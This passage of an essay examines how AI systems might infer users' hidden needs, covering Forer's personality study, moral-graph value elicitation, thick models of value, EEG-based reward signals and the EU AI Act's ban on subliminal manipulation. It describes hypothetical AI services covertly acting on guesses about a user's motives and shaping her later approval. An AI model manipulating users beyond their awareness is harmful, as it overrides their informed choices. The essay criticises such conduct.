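Quick, unnoticed reactions include prejudice and fear. Agan and colleagues found evidence that Facebook's News Feed had picked up a racial bias of this kind from its users, few of whom would want a system to serve that bias more faithfully. Mommaerts could answer that prejudice belongs to the ego and that only compassion comes from the total self. But he would then be sorting reactions by whether they are good rather than by how deep they lie, and a designer could apply the same moral standard without a theory of a hidden self. The experimental evidence also gives little reason to think that non-conscious processing is wiser than deliberation.

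Isaiah Berlin warned in a 1958 lecture on liberty that once rulers believe people have a "real" self whose wishes differ from the ones they express, they can ignore or bully those people and claim to be acting on their behalf. A company with a theory of its users' real needs could do something similar, though far more gently, to hundreds of millions of people at once. For example, it might decide that its users need calm and show them less news about a war they would want to know about.

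AURELIS rejects force. In *A.I.-Human Value Alignment*, Mommaerts asks his chatbot Lisa what it would do if an AI system prioritised efficiency and a human team that valued creativity refused to yield. Lisa recommends listening to the team's concerns, presenting data, running pilot projects and introducing the change gradually while the team keeps control. This is much better than coercion, but every step is meant to show the team the benefits of blending the two values, and none allows for the possibility that the team was right to refuse.

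Defenders of mild paternalism point out that designers can't avoid influencing people. The next clip either starts by itself or waits for a tap, and that choice affects the woman's night. That seems right, and it means that ignoring her needs is not neutral. It is a good argument for defaults she can see and undo, such as a pause at midnight, but a much weaker one for acting on a secret guess about her motives, which she can't undo because she doesn't know about it.

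### Testing a guess about somebody

One reply to these objections is to let the person judge later. If the service pauses the feed and the woman is glad the next morning, her endorsement counts in favour of the pause even though she objected at the time. Parents and teachers often rely on this kind of later approval. This test also makes the fourth target less mysterious, because a need that nobody ever recognises would fail it.

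However, people are easy to convince that somebody has understood them. In a 1949 paper, the psychologist Bertram Forer described giving 39 students the same personality sketch and telling each of them that it was based on a test they had taken. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. If the service told the woman that she is more anxious about work than she lets on, she might well agree, but most other people awake at that hour might agree too.

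Later endorsement is worth even less if the system has shaped it. Suppose the service infers that the woman needs calm, shows her meditation videos for six months, and then asks whether she is glad. If she says yes, the service may have found a need she already had, or the videos may have given her a new taste. Edelman and colleagues raise this problem for long conversations with chatbots, where it becomes hard to separate what users would have said themselves from suggestions they accepted. They conclude that satisfaction may reflect successful elicitation or subtle manipulation, "with no clear way to tell the difference".

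A comparison group would help. The service could show some people the videos it predicts they need and others videos about a different hobby chosen at random, such as running. If 80% of both groups are glad afterwards, the figure is no evidence that the service found anyone's hidden need. The service could also ask people beforehand what would count as an improvement, but this would undervalue changes that people can appreciate only afterwards, such as learning to enjoy difficult music.

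Predictions provide a test that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. If the woman is avoiding the meeting, she should stay up later before meetings than before free days, and go to bed earlier if her manager cancels. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes a study that tests a language model's account of people's moral outlook this way. The model infers a player's attitude to privacy from a role-playing game. A few days later, the player answers ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a café flyer to get a discount, and the researchers compare the answers with the model's predictions. They also compare these predictions with those from versions of the model without its anthropological framework, to see whether the framework improves the predictions.

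Ten questions provide weak evidence about a single person, since a model guessing at random would get at least eight right about one time in 18. The answers are also statements about imaginary situations, so the test measures how well the model predicts what people say rather than what they need.

Prediction fails as a test of a guess about someone's motives when the system can influence the outcome. If the video service acts on a guess that the woman watches to avoid meetings, it might offer her especially soothing clips the night before one. She would stay up later on those nights, and the guess would look correct. Even an accurate prediction would show only what keeps her awake, not whether she should face the meeting, look for another job, or enjoy her videos in peace.

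### Finding the values behind a choice

Klingefjord and colleagues built a method that helps people put into words what they could not state at first. They define values as the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are only a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. The wish for intimacy reflects something the person cares about, while being open is a practical requirement.

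The method works as follows:

1. A participant picks a difficult question that somebody might ask a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
2. A chatbot interviews the participant about what the answer should take into account. If they offer a slogan, it asks what good the slogan protects, or what they paid attention to in a similar choice of their own.
3. The chatbot writes a "values card" listing what the participant attends to, and they edit it until they are satisfied.
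4. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants say whether the person in each story became wiser.
5. If most participants say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The result is a "moral graph".

The researchers used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, to find the highest-ranked values in each context. If people judge value A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the votes for A also add to D's support.

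They tried this with 500 people chosen to represent the American population by age, sex and politics. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among people who had had or considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers simply counted votes.

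The stories are the study's weak point because the researchers designed the prompts so that GPT-4 would present each change as a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could check this by having GPT-4 write an equally good story that presents the reverse change as a gain in wisdom. If participants approved of both, their votes would reflect how well the stories were written.

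Participants chose values that others had written for a different question about as often (38.3% of the time) as values written for their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. The result would also occur if the cards, like Forer's personality sketch, were agreeable enough to suit almost anything.

If a chatbot interviewed the woman about evenings when videos had been worth her time, she might realise that she likes finding clips to send to her friends. The service could then help her find them and finish sooner. This would serve a want she hadn't been able to state, without overruling her. But the interview can only find wants that she recognises once they are put into words. The 2024 paper also doesn't train a model on the graph, so it doesn't show whether people would be better off with such a model.

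### "Thick" models of value

Moral graphs are one example of what Edelman and colleagues call thick models of value. A thin model is a ranking, or a sentence such as "be helpful". A thick model limits what counts as a value. It might require that a value be part of living well, be something people could justify to each other, or correct a mistake in an earlier value. They compare these limits to a grammar, which restricts how people can form sentences without telling them what to say.

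With such a model, a system could in principle distinguish the woman's wish for company from her habit of tapping, because only the wish has the right form to be a value. If she asked for help with "healthy living", the assistant would ask whether she meant enjoying physical activity or improving her test results. Edelman and colleagues warn that a system that infers people's "true" values without such constraints may project its own interpretations onto them.

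They also propose changing what companies are paid for. An intermediary would negotiate on behalf of thousands of users and pay an AI company according to how much the company had benefited them, as judged by their own values. The video service would then lose money when it kept people up against their wishes. But someone would have to measure the benefit, and the company would have a strong motive to influence the measurement.

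Edelman and colleagues describe this work as "still mostly theoretical", and they list how to distinguish real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question. The grammar is also less neutral than it sounds. If the woman watches silly clips just because they make her laugh, a model that looks for something she honours or cherishes might dismiss this as a passing taste, even though she may think laughing is a good way to spend half an hour.

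### Signals from the brain

Other researchers use brain recordings instead of words. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When people see something go wrong, the recording often shows a characteristic response called an error-related potential. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) explains that engineers find this response attractive as a reward signal because people produce it automatically, so a robot could learn from it without interrupting them. Many earlier systems treated the response as a yes or no, and many needed calibration for each user.

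*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) tested the idea with EEG data from 12 people. For each person, a neural network decoded the error responses, and the researchers gave its output a weight in the learning program's feedback, with 0.3 working best. Programs with this feedback learned faster than programs that received only an occasional reward for the task. This held for nearly all 12 people, including some whose signals the network decoded only moderately well.

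*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) uses EEG to estimate how satisfied people are with computer-generated images, and adjusts the generation to match. The method is meant particularly for people with speech or motor impairments, for example from amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Such people may know exactly what they want but be unable to say it. Serving them doesn't raise worries about overruling people, because the brain signal replaces an answer they would give if they could.

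The woman can speak, and for her the signal would add less than it seems to. An error response shows that something differed from what she expected or intended, which is useful when a robot reaches for the wrong cup, but it doesn't show whether she values what happened. A person used to male surgeons might produce a similar response on meeting a female one. If the service had her EEG, it could probably measure more precisely how strongly a clip holds her attention in its first second, and so get better at keeping her awake. She also couldn't withhold the response the way she can decline to answer a question.

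### Influence beyond awareness in European law

European law treats influence on processes that people are unaware of as a possible wrong. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some AI systems that use, in the wording quoted by Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness". It also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on how it interprets the ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, they list four conditions, all of which must hold:

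1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

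The video service meets the first condition. It might meet the third, if the woman would have stopped watching had the clips not started automatically. The second is doubtful, because she can see the clips and is unaware only of their effect on her. One short night's sleep is hardly significant harm, though months of lost sleep might be. The feed is therefore probably legal under this article. A neighbouring ban protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. Simont Braun's *Boundaries Of AI* (2026) gives the guidelines' example of a game that monitors children and uses personalised, addictive rewards to keep them playing.

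Lawyers could disagree about whether the article prohibits influence meant to benefit the person. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, legislators extended the original proposal to cover harmful effects that nobody intended. But according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines apply the ban to purposefully manipulative techniques only if the system's provider or user intends significant harm. On that reading, a company might be free to influence people without their awareness for their own benefit, as a service would if it silently acted on its guess about the meeting. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which may read the article more strictly. The older EU directive on audiovisual media already bans subliminal techniques in advertising, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* points out, and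 that ban does not require proof of harm.

The AI Act rejects the Cartesian model of the person in one respect by assuming that a technique can change people's decisions without their noticing. But it protects their ability to make an informed decision, and does not require anyone to find out what they want deep down. A court would compare the woman's decision with the one she would have made without the technique, which is already hard to establish. The Act's recitals also leave lawful psychological treatment outside the ban, for example when the patient has explicitly consented. The law can therefore allow a therapist to work on motives that a patient is unaware of while forbidding a company to exploit them.

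The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the July 2026 amendments, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems, left it in force. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). The Commission's AI Office enforces the bans for AI built into the largest online platforms, and national authorities handle most other systems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). No authority appears to have announced a penalty under Article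 5(1)(a) yet, so it is still unclear how severe a harm such as lost sleep must be to count as significant.
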